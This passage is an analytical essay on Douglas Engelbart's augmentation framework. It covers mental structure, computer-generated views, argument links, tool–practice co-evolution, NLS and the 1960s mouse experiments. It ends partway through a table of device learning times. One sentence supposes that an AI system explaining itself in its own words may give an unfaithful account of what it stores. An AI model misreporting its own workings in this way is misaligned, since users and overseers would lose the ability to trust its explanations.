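Awetý, another Brazilian language, has twenty number expressions, and da Silva Sinha and colleagues show that speakers build them from hands and feet. Ten means roughly "our hands are complete" and twenty "our feet are complete", while the expressions for six to nine describe crossing over to the other hand. When the researchers asked people to count objects, the speakers matched the objects to their fingers, then looked down at their feet for quantities above ten. A way of handling numbers outside the head has shaped the language here, as one would expect from Engelbart's hypothesis.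 The twelve speakers tested matched quantities of up to 20 with average accuracies of 87.5% to 97%, depending on the task. They were a little less accurate than twelve Portuguese speakers, but the samples were too small to settle whether the groups really differ. The matching tasks also stopped at 20, so they don't show how speakers handle quantities for which Awetý has no number expression.

Counting on fingers is hard to classify in Engelbart's scheme. Fingers are outside the head, but he drew the boundary between human and artifact at the skin, so counting on them is an explicit-human process. He included speech, which also needs no artifact, as a way of handling symbols outside the head, but his examples of handling them by hand all involved artifacts, such as a stick and sand or pencil and paper.

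An abacus is an artifact, but practiced users can learn to calculate without it by picturing the beads. In Engelbart's terms, they have turned a composite process into an explicit-human one, using a mental method that comes from the instrument. The tool influences thought directly in this case, since the calculation can proceed through images of beads instead of number words. This is evidence of a different way of doing arithmetic, not of greater general intellectual ability.

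Language models offer a further test because they produce words. If people who use them begin to favor the models' vocabulary, the tool has changed their language. Speech would be better evidence than writing, since people can paste a model's text into a document without adopting its words. Even so, a speaker may be reading a script that a model wrote. A person who starts saying "delve into" instead of "look into" has changed a symbol but kept the concept. To find out whether people's thinking has changed, researchers would have to take the model away and compare how they approach problems with how similar people who never used it do.

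## What it means to comprehend something in the model

Changing how someone thinks, rather than which words they use, means changing what Engelbart called their mental structure. On page 32 of the 1962 report, he defined this as the internal organization of a person's conscious and unconscious images, associations or concepts that gives them understanding and a basis for judgment, intuition and action. He didn't claim to know what the mind organizes, and added "or whatever it is" to the list. Psychologists already used the term "cognitive structure", but he put off adopting it until he was surer what they meant by it.

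Engelbart's account of comprehension rests on an assumption about how people solve complex problems. When the human in an H-LAM/T system makes the decision that settles such a problem, that decision comes from the person's mental structure as it stands at that moment. Everything the system has done on the problem before then serves mainly to prepare the mental structure for the decision. On this view, the architect's sketches, lists and calculations are mainly a way to help the architect understand the building well enough to settle on a design.

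The first part of the assumption is hard to deny but isn't very informative, because even a lucky guess comes from the state of the guesser's mind. The second part is more informative because it lets us judge tools by how well they prepare a person to decide.

### From process to mental structure

Engelbart tentatively distinguished five kinds of structuring, four of which form a chain. Suppose a householder wants to know why the electricity bill has risen from $60 a month to $75. Process structuring is organizing the steps of the work, such as collecting the old bills and copying out the figures. Symbol structuring is arranging the marks, here in a table with columns for the price per unit and the units used. Concept structuring is arranging the ideas behind the marks, in this case that a bill is a price multiplied by an amount. Mental structuring happens in the householder's head, when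 they realize that they used 300 units a month in both years and that the price rose from 20 cents to 25. They can now look for a cheaper supplier instead of a new refrigerator.

The fifth kind, physical structuring, is the construction of the artifacts. On page 38, Engelbart matched process structuring to methodology ("plus a little more"), and concept and symbol structuring together to language. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, describes language in the model only as "the way the human structures concepts". That leaves out symbols, the part of language that a computer can store and display. Mental structuring has no counterpart among artifacts, language and methodology because they exist to support it. Engelbart wrote that the system handles concepts and symbols "in service to the mental structure" (p. 37).

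Each kind of structuring limits the next. If copying out the figures took a week, the householder might never make the table, and without the table they might never think of separating price from use. The earlier kinds also depend on the later ones, since people need some understanding to organize the steps. The choice of symbols matters too, as with Arabic and Roman numerals. Engelbart thought a graph would probably work better than a table for a large set of figures.

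Engelbart knew least about how concepts become part of a person's mental structure. He assumed that for any unit of comprehension, somebody could lay out a concept structure and present it so that the recipient forms a corresponding mental structure (p. 34). The assumption is plausible for the price of electricity but less so for a mechanic's feel for an overtightened bolt, which may come only with practice.

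On page 33, Engelbart offered three comparisons for how a mental structure develops, without choosing between them. A gardener provides good conditions and lets the plants grow. A basketball team has to practice for a long time before its skills combine. A machine works as soon as someone has assembled the parts correctly. If a mental structure is like a machine, a clear enough display could produce understanding at once. If it is more like a basketball team, people also have to work with the material, however good the display is. Engelbart left the question to experiment and argued that research on augmentation didn't have to wait for a theory of the mind, because schools already give people experiences that lead to behavior showing new comprehension.

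### Right answers without comprehension

Under Engelbart's assumption, a person who gets a correct result has not comprehended it if their mental structure stays the same. Suppose a householder follows a price-comparison app's recommendation to switch to a supplier that charges 20 cents a unit, and the app gives no reason. The advice is right and saves $15 a month. A year later the bill rises to $80 because a faulty freezer has pushed consumption up to 400 units a month. A householder who had made the table would know to compare the price and the amount again and would see that switching won't help, but one who had only followed the app couldn't tell this increase from the first.

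An app that tells a householder which supplier is cheaper changes what they know a little, so comprehension has to mean more than any change in the mind. The person has to grasp the relationships that bear on the decisions they will face. Engelbart didn't spell this out, but it fits his description of mental structure as a person's "operating model" of their universe, from which their behavior comes. Such a model has to work for more than one case.

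One right decision is also poor evidence of comprehension. Nobody can inspect a mental structure, so Engelbart had to rely on behavior. Both householders would have behaved the same way in the first year and differed only once the circumstances changed.

The app has solved a problem without developing the user's comprehension. It is still useful, because better solutions also count as augmentation in Engelbart's sense, and someone with no interest in electricity may be content with the saving.

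### Views of a structure that nobody can read

The electricity figures fit on a sheet of paper. For larger problems, Engelbart expected the computer to hold a symbol structure far more complicated than anyone could draw, and to show the person one part at a time. He called each display a view (pp. 35–37). People reading on paper get a different view by looking elsewhere on the sheet or picking up another. A computer can also produce views that nobody has written down, such as by collecting every statement that bears on one consideration, or by replacing technical words with the reader's own definitions.

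Engelbart wrote that the stored structure might be "nearly incomprehensible to the direct inspection of a human", except in tiny pieces. He thought that what the computer stores "need be none of our concern", as long as the display fits the way people think their information is organized. The person specifies what they need at that moment, and the computer assembles the relevant parts and uses standard rules to translate them into symbols on the screen. If the person edits the view, the computer works the change into the stored structure and detects some of the inconsistencies in the person's thinking. On page 125, Engelbart drew a practical conclusion for manufacturers, conjecturing that storing reference material as microfilm images would prove less valuable than people presumed, because a computer has to be able to read the material to generate views of it.

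Views produce comprehension only if they are faithful to what the computer stores. Engelbart assumed this when he mentioned standard translation rules. If a program only selects and rearranges statements, somebody can check its rules, but an AI system that explains itself in its own words may give an unfaithful account. Even an accurate view can mislead by leaving something out, as a view of everything that bears on the price of electricity would leave out the faulty freezer. A view can also be faithful to stored figures that are wrong.

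The person also has to know what to ask for. Someone who has never thought of separating price from use won't ask to see them separately. Engelbart returned to this problem in a fictional demonstration on pages 73 to 114, in which an expert user called Joe shows a visitor a computer system several years ahead of its time. Joe says asking questions is a very effective way to comprehend a structure, but only with "practice and good strategy". His group is also learning to make the computer detect certain reasons to change a plan and report them without being asked (p. 98). This helps with the kinds of oversight its programmers anticipated.

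Finally, the person has to be able to combine the views in their mind. Suppose a structure contains 1,000 statements and the screen shows ten at a time. A hundred screens would show every statement once, but only 4,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs, less than 1%, would appear together. The statements in most pairs are unrelated, and a good program would group the related ones. But when a conclusion depends on two statements that never appear together, the person has to keep one in mind while looking at the other.

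### "How come?" and "So what?"

Joe deals with this by displaying the connections themselves (pp. 81–89). He has the visitor dictate impressions of the system, which fill five screens, and then shows how to turn them into an argument. He explains that an argument is a network, because a statement typically depends on only some of those before it. People usually write it as a series of statements because that form suits paper.

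Joe illustrates this with statements labeled A to F. Engelbart made a slip here, which is already in the original printing. He listed E twice, first as depending on D and B and then as depending on C. The simplest correction is to combine the two, so that E depends on B, C and D. Joe's letters don't stand for anything in particular, but an argument about a roof fits them:

| Statement | Depends on | Supports |
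|---|---|---|
| A. The roof is 40 years old. | Nothing here | B, F |
| B. The roof will probably leak within a few years. | A | E |
| C. Repairing water damage would cost more than a new roof. | Nothing here | E |
| D. The household has $20,000 in savings. | Nothing here | E, F |
| E. The household should replace the roof this year. | B, C, D | F |
| F. The household should ask roofers to quote for replacing a 40-year-old roof for at most $20,000. | A, D, E | Nothing here |

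Joe's system records each dependence as an "antecedent link", and this argument has seven. A user who asks "How come?" about a statement follows its links backward. If someone asks it about F, the computer leaves only F and the three statements it directly depends on, A, D and E, on the screen. From E the links lead back to B, C and D, and from B to A. The search ends there, because A, C and D are the premises. Anyone who objects to asking for quotes now knows that they have to dispute one of those premises, or the reasoning that leads to B, E or F.

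Asking "So what?" means following the same links forward. Suppose the builder's records show that the roof is only 15 years old. A supports B and F, and B supports E, so the household has to reconsider B, E and F, but not C or D. If instead the savings turn out to be smaller, the household has to reconsider E and F, but not the likelihood of a leak.

A careful reader could do this for six statements without a computer, but not so easily for several hundred scattered through months of notes. Joe can also turn the network into a diagram of dots and lines, with each statement below the ones it depends on. He uses one screen for the details and the other to see where they belong. The system can enlarge the area he is studying and compress the rest, so that he keeps his "feel for the whole structure". A third question, "What's this?", is about the meaning of a single statement, and the computer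 helps answer it by diagramming the sentence or displaying definitions.

The links show a person where to look but not what to conclude. E would probably still hold if a few hundred dollars in savings were lost, but not if the roof turned out to be sound, yet the links from E to D and to B look the same. Joe can rank the statements behind a conclusion by importance, and his group tags some kinds of dependence in the arguments for its plans (p. 99), but somebody still has to judge how strong each reason is.

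It also matters who makes the links. The visitor helps Joe pick out the antecedents, and so must think about what each statement rests on. By the end of the demonstration, the computer installs links and tags for people to use when they study a structure (p. 113). This saves work, but people can follow a ready-made link without thinking about why it is there. If mental structures develop through practice, as in the comparison with a basketball team, then the computer takes away some of the practice that would have built them.

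### The newcomer and the helper

Before Joe explains anything, the visitor watches him work and can't make sense of what he is doing, despite having read the general theory and expecting no surprises (pp. 74–76). The screens show familiar words mixed with special abbreviations and other symbols, and hardly anything that looks like a sentence. The visitor can't even tell which of Joe's actions belong together. Joe says he can't explain the system's higher capabilities without first explaining the lower ones, and that a person who didn't understand the lower ones would have a "rather shallow" comprehension of the system. Much later in the demonstration, more of the display looks meaningful to the visitor, but parts are still puzzling (p. 92).

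A display is therefore comprehensible only to people trained in the language and methods behind it. Joe has that training, so a screen that is useful to him is a jumble to the visitor. A manager or inspector looking over a user's shoulder may be unable to follow the work, even if the tool gives the user excellent views. As a partial answer, Engelbart has Joe's colleagues leave "road signs" in their structures to guide visitors (p. 91), and Joe reports that people from fields as different as sociology and law became capable users after 15 hours of training (p. 107). But Engelbart invented both Joe and these results, so they are evidence only of what he hoped for.

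Another passage describes people doing good work without understanding all of it. Joe asks the visitor to imagine an inventor with a superbly equipped workshop and a specialist helper who knows the manuals thoroughly but has no advanced theoretical training (pp. 100–101). The helper does the routine work. When a step requires a larger view of the situation, he gives the inventor enough information to take that step and then carries on. These steps often come partway through a complicated routine, which the two can carry out properly without either understanding its "over-all nature".

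Other people presumably understood at least parts of the routine, since the manuals draw on what theoreticians, equipment builders and technicians know, but those people are not in the workshop. Joe works in a similar way when he has the computer name and define a new category. For a little over a minute the computer is "in the executive seat", asking him questions and choosing each one based on his previous answers (p. 111). Joe doesn't have to remember the rules it applies, but he can study the finished definition, take it apart and check its references.

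### How much a person has to understand

The newcomer's experience suggests that people have to understand a system from the bottom up, whereas the inventor seems to need to understand only the steps he takes himself. Engelbart didn't reconcile the two passages, but the newcomer wants to understand Joe's system, while the inventor wants to build something. Either kind of understanding can suit a person's "particular needs". Joe also says that somebody who wants to modify a process has to comprehend "the relevant features" of how it works and why it was designed that way (p. 96), which is less than everything about it.

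The most consistent reading is that people have to understand whatever is relevant to the decisions they make. The inventor needs to know only the stated value to set a dial to it. But to decide whether to run the routine, accept the result or change the procedure, he needs to know what the routine is for, when it works and what else depends on it. A person making decisions about the whole has to understand the whole, though not every part.

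Joe makes a decision of this kind when he considers reversing two steps in his method for filing stray pieces of information (pp. 99–100). He doesn't know what else depends on their order, so he asks the computer. In about three seconds it traces a series of links and finds that the change would cripple a feature of the process he uses to review his plans. Joe doesn't need to have the entire system in his head, but he does need to suspect that the order might matter, or he wouldn't search at all. The computer can search automatically only because his group has tagged links that concern timing. For other kinds of dependence, he would have to do more of the searching himself.

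The inventor is in a weaker position because the helper judges which steps are too big for the inventor and how much information he needs to take them. Suppose a helper is arranging the new roof and asks the householder to choose between quotes of $16,000 and $19,000. If the cheaper quote leaves out $5,000 for removing the old roof, choosing it would cost the householder $21,000, which is more than either quote and more than their savings. They couldn't tell this from the information they received.

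People who understand only the steps where they make decisions therefore still need to know enough about the other steps to notice when information is missing, or have a good reason to trust whoever selected the information. Engelbart offered no way to tell how much is enough. His assumption on page 32 also applies only when the human makes the key decision. If the artifact made it, the assumption would not require anyone's mental structure to be ready.

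## How tools and working practices change one another

In Engelbart's model, a change in tools tends to change methods, and vice versa. Either change also alters what a person has to understand about their work. Engelbart explained how on pages 13 and 14 of his 1962 report, using an imaginary writing machine that copies text.

### The writing machine

The machine is a fast electric typewriter that adds an invisible code to the characters it prints. A wire connects it to a reading stylus, which the user holds like a pencil. When the user runs the stylus along a printed line, the machine recognizes the characters and types them again. The user can move the stylus faster than the machine types, because the machine stores the characters and catches up while the user thinks about what to copy next.

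The writing machine first changes how people draft. Engelbart gave no times, but as an illustration, someone who types 50 words a minute would need 50 minutes to retype a 2,500-word proposal on an ordinary typewriter, even if nine-tenths of the words stayed the same. With the machine, they would type only the 250 new words, which takes five minutes, and might spend another ten copying the rest with the stylus. They could produce three drafts in less time than one used to take, so they wouldn't have to get the order right before starting. Engelbart expected such a writer to put down thoughts in any order, look back over them for further ideas, and compile a reordered draft whenever they became too tangled to follow.

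Easy copying also affects filing. Suppose the writer wants to keep a file of every objection clients have raised. Someone has to copy each objection into the file, and later copy it out again for each relevant proposal. On an ordinary typewriter, this may be more trouble than it is worth. Engelbart thought that people who could update their records easily would take on the extra work of keeping special files, which they would add to and draw on in their current work.

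The files in turn make more complex procedures practical, so a device for copying text also changes how the writer deals with clients. The writer could check every new proposal against all the earlier objections before sending it. Few people would keep up that routine if they had to search through a cabinet of old letters.

In this example, the change moves up the hierarchy of capabilities. Engelbart wrote that change can also move down, when a new capability at a higher level uses possibilities that were "latent" at lower ones. He gave no example of this, but the file of objections provides one. Any typist could always have put a code such as COST at the start of a paragraph, but there was little reason to do so until the file existed. Now the code helps the writer find all the objections about price. This makes the file more useful, so the change moves back up the hierarchy.

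Engelbart concluded that one new device could lead to an extensive redesign of how a person works. He believed intellectual tools and methods had been evolving in this way "since the first human brain appeared". He also thought researchers would have to follow such chains of possibilities throughout the hierarchy.

But Engelbart's account includes only improvements. Easy copying also spreads mistakes, so a wrong price in one proposal can end up in ten others. The stylus reads only text from this machine or one like it, so at first it would be useless for the writer's old papers and most letters from other people. Somebody also has to notice each new possibility and find time to try it, and a writer who uses the machine only to retype final copies faster will never start the file.

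### Regeneration

Better ways of handling symbols can improve a person's thinking, which can in turn improve how they handle symbols. The householder who made a table of electricity bills came to see a bill as a price multiplied by an amount. That idea can help them keep better records next year, for instance by writing down the meter reading every week instead of just keeping the bills. If the readings show that consumption jumps in cold weather, the householder may decide to record the temperature too.

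Engelbart called this dependence "cyclic" and "regenerative" (pp. 38–39). He thought most people, when they first considered using computers to aid the intellect, imagined only a "one-pass improvement", in which the machine helps with an existing task and nothing further follows. He found this picture "relatively barren". He expected people to use the improved system to develop new concepts and procedures that they could not have organized without it.

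A simple formula, which is not Engelbart's, illustrates the difference. Suppose a new tool first improves performance by *s*, and each round of improvement leads to another that is a fraction *f* of its size. As long as *f* is below 1, the total gain is

*s* + *sf* + *sf*² + … = *s*/(1 − *f*).

If the first round adds 10% (*s*) and each later round adds half as much as the one before (*f* = 0.5), the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%. If *f* is zero, the improvement ends after one pass.

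| Fraction returned by each round (*f*) | Gain after five rounds | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | No ceiling |

The eventual gain depends heavily on *f*. Raising *f* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the gain, although the two cases look much alike after five rounds. It could therefore be hard to tell from a project's early results whether the eventual improvement will be modest or very large. Engelbart never estimated *f*, so his expectation of a "tremendous" payoff has no numerical basis. The fraction is also unlikely to stay constant, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first.

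The word "regenerative" was already familiar in electronics, where it describes a circuit that feeds part of its output back to strengthen its input. If the feedback is strong enough, the signal grows until the components can't carry any more. In the formula, a system of people and tools with an *f* of 1 or above would have no limit, but in practice it would presumably be limited by things such as the number of hours people can work.

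Engelbart planned his research to take advantage of the loop. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to help achieve the next ones, and he wanted the first prototype to help computer programmers (pp. 3–4). Unlike an architect, who can use better tools to design better buildings, a programmer can also use them to build better tools for programmers. The Doug Engelbart Institute's guide to the 1962 report quotes him as saying that the researchers would use their positive results to improve the means by which they worked.

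Engelbart applied this to organizations in his 1992 paper. He labeled an organization's ordinary work A, the activity of improving that work B, and the activity of improving B itself C. An investment in A gives a single boost, one in B raises the rate at which A improves, and one in C raises the rate at which that rate increases. Suppose an organization's performance is 100 and rises by two points a year, so that it would reach 120 after ten years:

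- A single investment in A that adds ten points at the start brings it to 130.
- An investment in B that raises the yearly gain from two points to three also brings it to 130, and puts it ahead from then on.
- An investment in C that makes each year's gain half a point larger than the last, starting from two, brings it to 142.5.

Engelbart described investments in B and C as "single and double compounding, if you wish". The gains in this example don't compound as interest does, because the size of each gain doesn't depend on earlier ones. That would require the feedback he added next, in which B and C also use some of their own products. For example, a team that develops a better way to run meetings can use it in its own meetings.

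### Slow markets and guided evolution

Engelbart wrote that existing or near-future technology could give professionals equipment for quickly duplicating and rearranging text before their eyes (p. 16). He thought such equipment would normally enter the market slowly. Each product would differ only a little from what people expected, and people would change their habits gradually. There would be a market for something more radical only after enough of these small changes had accumulated.

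Besides being slow, changing a system in small steps can miss improvements that depend on changing several parts together. Suppose a copying machine by itself saves a writer two hours a week but takes three to operate and maintain. A file of objections on its own saves one hour and takes two to keep up by hand. Someone who tries either without the other loses an hour a week and gives it up. But if the two together save eight hours and take five, a writer who adopts both gains three hours a week.

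Engelbart proposed guiding the evolution instead. Researchers would explore combined changes throughout the hierarchy of capabilities, and their findings would help manufacturers design products with long-range value. Competitive people would see demonstrations of the new methods and want the equipment, which would create a market for the more radical devices (pp. 16–17), including the digital computer for one person's use.

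Engelbart relied on buyers to spread the results, so he didn't mean to replace the market. He wanted to show buyers something more ambitious than they would otherwise have asked for. He expected this approach to be "considerably more rapid" than the traditional process, but he didn't estimate either speed. A single research group guiding the process may also follow a mistaken idea for years, while competing firms try many ideas at once and drop the failures. Engelbart's group later tested guided evolution with its own computer system, NLS.

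### The human system and the tool system

Over the next thirty years, Engelbart restated the model several times. In *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems* (Engelbart, 1978), he described a cycle in which people change their methods as they get used to a comprehensive set of computer tools, and their new methods and skills then make it worthwhile to change the tools. He expected the cycle to continue for many years and to be even more dramatic in organizations than in individuals.

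In a paper for a Stanford conference in March 1980, published as *Evolving the Organization of the Future* (Engelbart, 1982), Engelbart distinguished artifacts from the Cultural System, his name for language, methodology, skills and knowledge, and attitudes together. He wrote that the elements in these categories greatly affect each other's evolution, and that a new artifact had almost always led to changes in the Cultural System as people took full advantage of the artifact.

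*Toward High-Performance Knowledge Workers* (Engelbart, 1982) compares knowledge workers to craftsmen, who need tools, methods, skills, knowledge, a language for discussing their craft, training and organization. Engelbart called the tools the Tool System and everything else the Human System. He argued that performance would improve "only through the co-evolution of these two sub-systems". He was therefore using the word "co-evolution" by April 1982, six years before the restatement that people often cite, and he may have used it earlier in talks or working notes.

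Engelbart's 1962 passages on the writing machine and regeneration describe co-evolution without using the word, referring instead to evolution and interdependence. The Doug Engelbart Institute's biography of him traces the concept to that work. So did Engelbart in *The Augmentation System Framework* (Engelbart and Hooper, 1988), a chapter that Kristina Hooper compiled from conversations with him and a talk he gave in October 1987. He recalled realizing, while building the original framework, that tools don't suddenly evolve by themselves and that "coevolution" involves everything that augments a person. He was speaking some 25 years later, so this is good evidence of how he understood his early work but not of the words he used at the time. *Bootstrapping* (Bardini, 2000), a history of Engelbart and the origins of personal computing, has "coevolution" in its subtitle.

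In 1962, Engelbart placed the boundary between the human and the rest of the system at a person's skin. By 1992, he had expanded the Human System to include language, methodology, paradigms and procedures, as well as customs and organizational roles that no single person carries in their head. He had also expanded the Tool System to include media, retrieval and communications.

The new line separates what an organization can buy from what its people have to develop, which is useful to anyone planning to introduce a new tool. The line is less clear for language, because a program's menus give its users words such as "folder" and "template", so part of their working language comes with the tool. Buying the program therefore slightly changes a firm's Human System, even before anyone is trained.

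Twenty years after proposing to redesign the whole system as an engineer would, Engelbart suspected that people might never know how to "design" the Human System and could at best guide its evolution. In a 1992 paper he explained that a "one-pass re-design" of any major part was not possible because everything depended so much on human processes. By "one-pass" he meant getting everything right the first time, whereas in 1962 he had used the term for an improvement that leads to no others.

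### When tools change faster than people

Tools and working practices influence each other, but Engelbart warned organizations in his 1980 conference paper that skills, knowledge, methods and roles take much longer to change than hardware and software.

A second formula, also only an illustration, shows how a gap can open when tools improve faster than people adapt to them. Suppose the power of the tools grows by *g* doublings per period, and people close a fraction *k* of the gap that existed at the start of each period. The gap grows until people close as much of it each period as the tools add, then settles at *g*/*k* doublings.

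For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of the tasks AI models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months in tests by METR, an organization that evaluates such models. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. The figure therefore describes how much work the models can do, not how well they or their users understand it.

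Rounding this to four months makes *g* equal to 1 for each four-month period. If people close a quarter of the gap in each period, *k* is 0.25, and the results for faster and slower tools are as follows:

| Tools double every | Gap settles at | Tools are ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 doublings | 16 |
| 8 months | 2 doublings | 4 |
| 24 months | 2/3 of a doubling | About 1.6 |

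In all three cases, people end up about 16 months behind the tools. Their practices then advance as fast as the tools do, but a 16-month lag leaves them much further behind when the tools double every four months rather than every two years. The gap also takes time to develop. If people start level with tools that double every four months, the tools are about five times ahead after a year and nearly ten times ahead after two.

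The formula assumes that people learn faster when they are further behind. They may do so at first, because they have more to gain, but their time for learning is limited. If people can advance only at a fixed rate below *g*, the gap keeps growing. Suppose their practices double in power every 24 months while the tools double every four months. The gap then grows by two and a half doublings a year, and after two years the tools are 32 times ahead.

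Engelbart offered no measure of how fast practices change, and it isn't obvious what doubling the power of a practice would mean. Not everyone needs to keep up with everything a tool can do. Someone who uses an AI model to draft short letters may not have to change their habits when the model becomes able to do a week's programming.

A large gap may still call for different practices, not just faster ones. In 1992, Engelbart argued that when critical features of a complex system change enough in scale, the system has to change in kind. His examples came from living things. A mosquito the size of a person couldn't stand, fly or breathe. An animal ten times larger in every dimension weighs a thousand times as much, but its legs have only a hundred times the cross-sectional area, so each unit of that area has to bear ten times the load.

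Organizations follow no equally exact law, but the comparison can still apply. A team that reads every report it receives may cope with twice as many by working harder, but with 16 times as many it needs a different method.

In the formula, the gap narrows if tools change more slowly or people change faster. Raising *k* from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one, the same effect as lengthening the tools' doubling time from four months to eight. Engelbart chose to help people change faster. He wrote in April 1982 that the Tool System was, or soon would be, "out of control", meaning that nobody could design the state it would be in five years later.

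Engelbart proposed to start with small teams. In 1980 he suggested five to ten people with special equipment and training, who would experiment with new skills, roles and ways of collaborating. In the 1988 chapter, Engelbart and Hooper gave the reasons: small groups can go through a cycle of change more quickly than large ones, experiments with them cost less, and their culture is easier to change. Engelbart preferred small teams to individuals because he saw the greatest opportunity in collaboration.

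When one team catches up with its tools, the rest of the organization still has to catch up itself. Engelbart compared the process to climbing a hill, with exploratory groups going first and the organization paying for their false starts. An internal unit could plan and coach, but every other group would have to do "its own scrambling and sweating". Small teams may therefore have a high *k* while the organization as a whole has a low one.

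### Who chooses the tools

An office worker whose employer replaces one program with another may feel that tools change working practices but not the reverse. Software firms decide what to make, managers decide what to buy, and the worker adapts. If tools and practices usually change this way, the term "co-evolution" makes the process sound friendlier than it is.

Engelbart thought people had to work for balanced co-evolution between the Tool System and the Human System. In 1980 he warned that the systems an organization buys strongly affect and limit its human side. In an April 1982 paper, he described a "disastrous default mode" in which technologists and market planners steer the Tool System and leave the Human System to adapt. He saw no danger of the reverse, because he couldn't imagine analysts, inventors and entrepreneurs serving the Human System with the same intensity.

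Practices do affect tools, even though the objection is right about the balance of power. In 2007, Twitter users began marking topics with a # sign, and the company later turned these marks into links. Established ways of working also influence what designers can do. Engelbart expected many older computer systems to remain in use for years, so his group designed AUGMENT, the commercial successor to NLS, to connect with them and translate their commands into a language that suited the user.

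Users' influence over AUGMENT also had limits. The system kept a profile for each user that specified how it should respond, such as how much feedback to give. But whether a particular user could change the profile was, in Engelbart's words, "an administrative decision".

Manufacturers also respond to the people who pay for a tool, who may not be the people who use it. In his 1978 paper, Engelbart distinguished between buying office systems to reduce the cost of support staff and buying them to make managers and professionals more effective. Secretaries and typists received 6.2% of office salaries and spent about 30% of their work on typing, so typing accounted for only about 2% of salaries. Managers and professionals received about 70%. Here, working practices influence tools only through the costs that managers choose to look at. If most firms buy machines to save on typing, manufacturers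 will develop better typing machines, even if the greater opportunity lies elsewhere.

Tools and practices can therefore co-evolve without affecting each other equally, and without the people who have to adapt getting a say. The concept of co-evolution still describes how they change, but it is less reassuring. Users' influence can be judged by whether they can modify a tool, refuse it, or get its makers to respond to what they have learned from using it.

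Engelbart recognized that a better balance was hard to achieve. People invest in improving skills and methods only if they expect it to bring benefits, but they had learned from their culture to expect progress from technology. He hoped to overcome this by having high-performance teams do real work in front of an organization's influential members, who would then experience the benefits for themselves.

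He also advised organizations to consider changes in the human system when deciding whether to replace a computer system. Suppose a new program would save a firm $50,000 in license fees, but 200 employees would each need ten hours to learn it, at $40 an hour. The retraining would cost $80,000, so a manager who compared only the fees would overlook that switching would lose the firm $30,000, unless the new program had other advantages.

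## What happened when Engelbart's group built such a system

Engelbart's group at SRI spent the 1960s building the kind of system he had proposed, which they called the oN-Line System (NLS). People used it to write, rearrange and link text on a screen, alone or together. On December 9, 1968, Engelbart demonstrated it for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco, in a session admirers later called "The Mother of All Demos". The audience followed his display on a screen 22 feet high while colleagues in Menlo Park, 30 miles away, joined in by video. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby recalled attending without knowing what to expect and being "completely blown away". He sought out William English, the engineer who seemed to be in charge of the technical side, and offered to help.

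Engelbart had hoped that demonstrations would create demand in this way. But a demonstration by practiced users can't show how long newcomers would take to learn the system, or whether it helps anyone solve problems.

### What NLS consisted of

Engelbart and English (1968), in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, described NLS when it had just begun to run on a new computer with twelve consoles, ten of them normally in the staff's offices. The artifacts at each console were a television display, a typewriter keyboard, a mouse and a keyset, which is a row of five keys for one hand. The display equipment alone cost about $5,500 per console.

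The users also had a new language for their documents. They divided every text into "statements" and numbered them as an outline, so that 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E. One statement could refer to another by number or by name, and the name still worked after someone rearranged the outline. Users chose what the computer displayed with brief codes. They could reduce a long report to something like a table of contents by showing only the first line of each statement in the top two levels, or show only the statements in which "memory" came within four words of "allocation". Engelbart had imagined such views in 1962, although NLS could not yet answer questions about a document.

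The group's methods included keeping its plans, programs, notes and memos in the computer and revising them continually, so that the files showed the current state of the project. The group also published papers as numbered outlines. Engelbart and English found that nearly everyone disliked reading this format at first but later preferred it. For meetings, the group placed six displays in the middle of a table for 20 people. All six showed the same view, which one person controlled while the others pointed at things with a large arrow.

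Training let people use the system quickly. A skilled user might change the number of levels and lines on the display several times in as many seconds, which is impossible for someone who still has to look up the codes.

The researchers were their own test subjects. They wrote a description of the NLS commands in a special language, and a translator program turned it into a working system. To change a command, they could often edit the description and run the translator again. Engelbart had planned this kind of regeneration. But Engelbart and English acknowledged that a system developed this way would reflect the needs of a team that builds computer systems.

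### Testing the mouse

In *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (1967), English, Engelbart and Berman compared the mouse with other ways of pointing at text on a screen: a light pen held up to the display, a joystick, the Grafacon (a knob on a pivoting arm), and a lever moved with one knee. Eight participants already knew the system to some extent, and three had used neither the system nor any of the devices.

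In each trial, a pattern of x's appeared at a random place on the screen. The participant pressed the space bar with the right hand, moved that hand to the device, pointed at the middle x and pressed a switch. In another version, the target was five x's, which stood for a word. The experienced participants practiced with each device for about two minutes, selected 32 targets of each type, and later went through the devices again in reverse order. The beginners had no practice and tried 80 single-character targets with each device. Only the beginners took the full test with the knee lever, because the group built it too late for the other series.

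The experienced participants were faster and more accurate with the mouse than with any other device. Card, English and Burr (1978), in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, give the earlier study's average mouse times as 1.93 seconds for a character and 1.68 seconds for a word, but point out that it didn't report how much the times varied. The beginners did better with the light pen and the knee lever than with the mouse. The knee lever had an advantage partly because participants didn't have to move a hand from the keyboard to reach it. Both groups were slowest and least accurate with the joystick.

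English, Engelbart and Berman thought beginners did well with the light pen because people naturally point at what they want, but many participants found holding the pen in the air tiring. The researchers concluded that the relative value of such devices "cannot be judged on the basis of their appeal to inexperienced users".

In the model, how well an artifact works depends on its user's training. An office manager who tried each device for five minutes might well have bought light pens for people who would have worked faster with mice after a week of use.

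Retellings tend to leave out this part of the result. *The Mouse and the Desktop*, a chapter of the book *Designing Interactions*, gives the common explanation that the mouse won "because it was the easiest to use". Engelbart later remembered it winning in every category.

The study is weak evidence about training, though. It included only three beginners, who may have differed from the experienced participants in other ways. Some of the experienced participants had also used the devices often. The light pen had a clumsy holder, and some targets were so bright that it picked up the neighboring character. The researchers warned against applying their results beyond the particular devices they tested.

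Card and colleagues provided better evidence by following the same people from first use until they had nearly stopped improving. They tested five undergraduates and excluded one who was much slower than the rest. The students used a mouse, a different joystick, "step keys" that moved the cursor by one character or line, and "text keys" that could also move it by a word or paragraph. The researchers fitted a learning curve for each device, which gives these times for moving the cursor to a target and selecting it:

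| Device | First 20 selections | After 1,200 selections |
|---|---|---|
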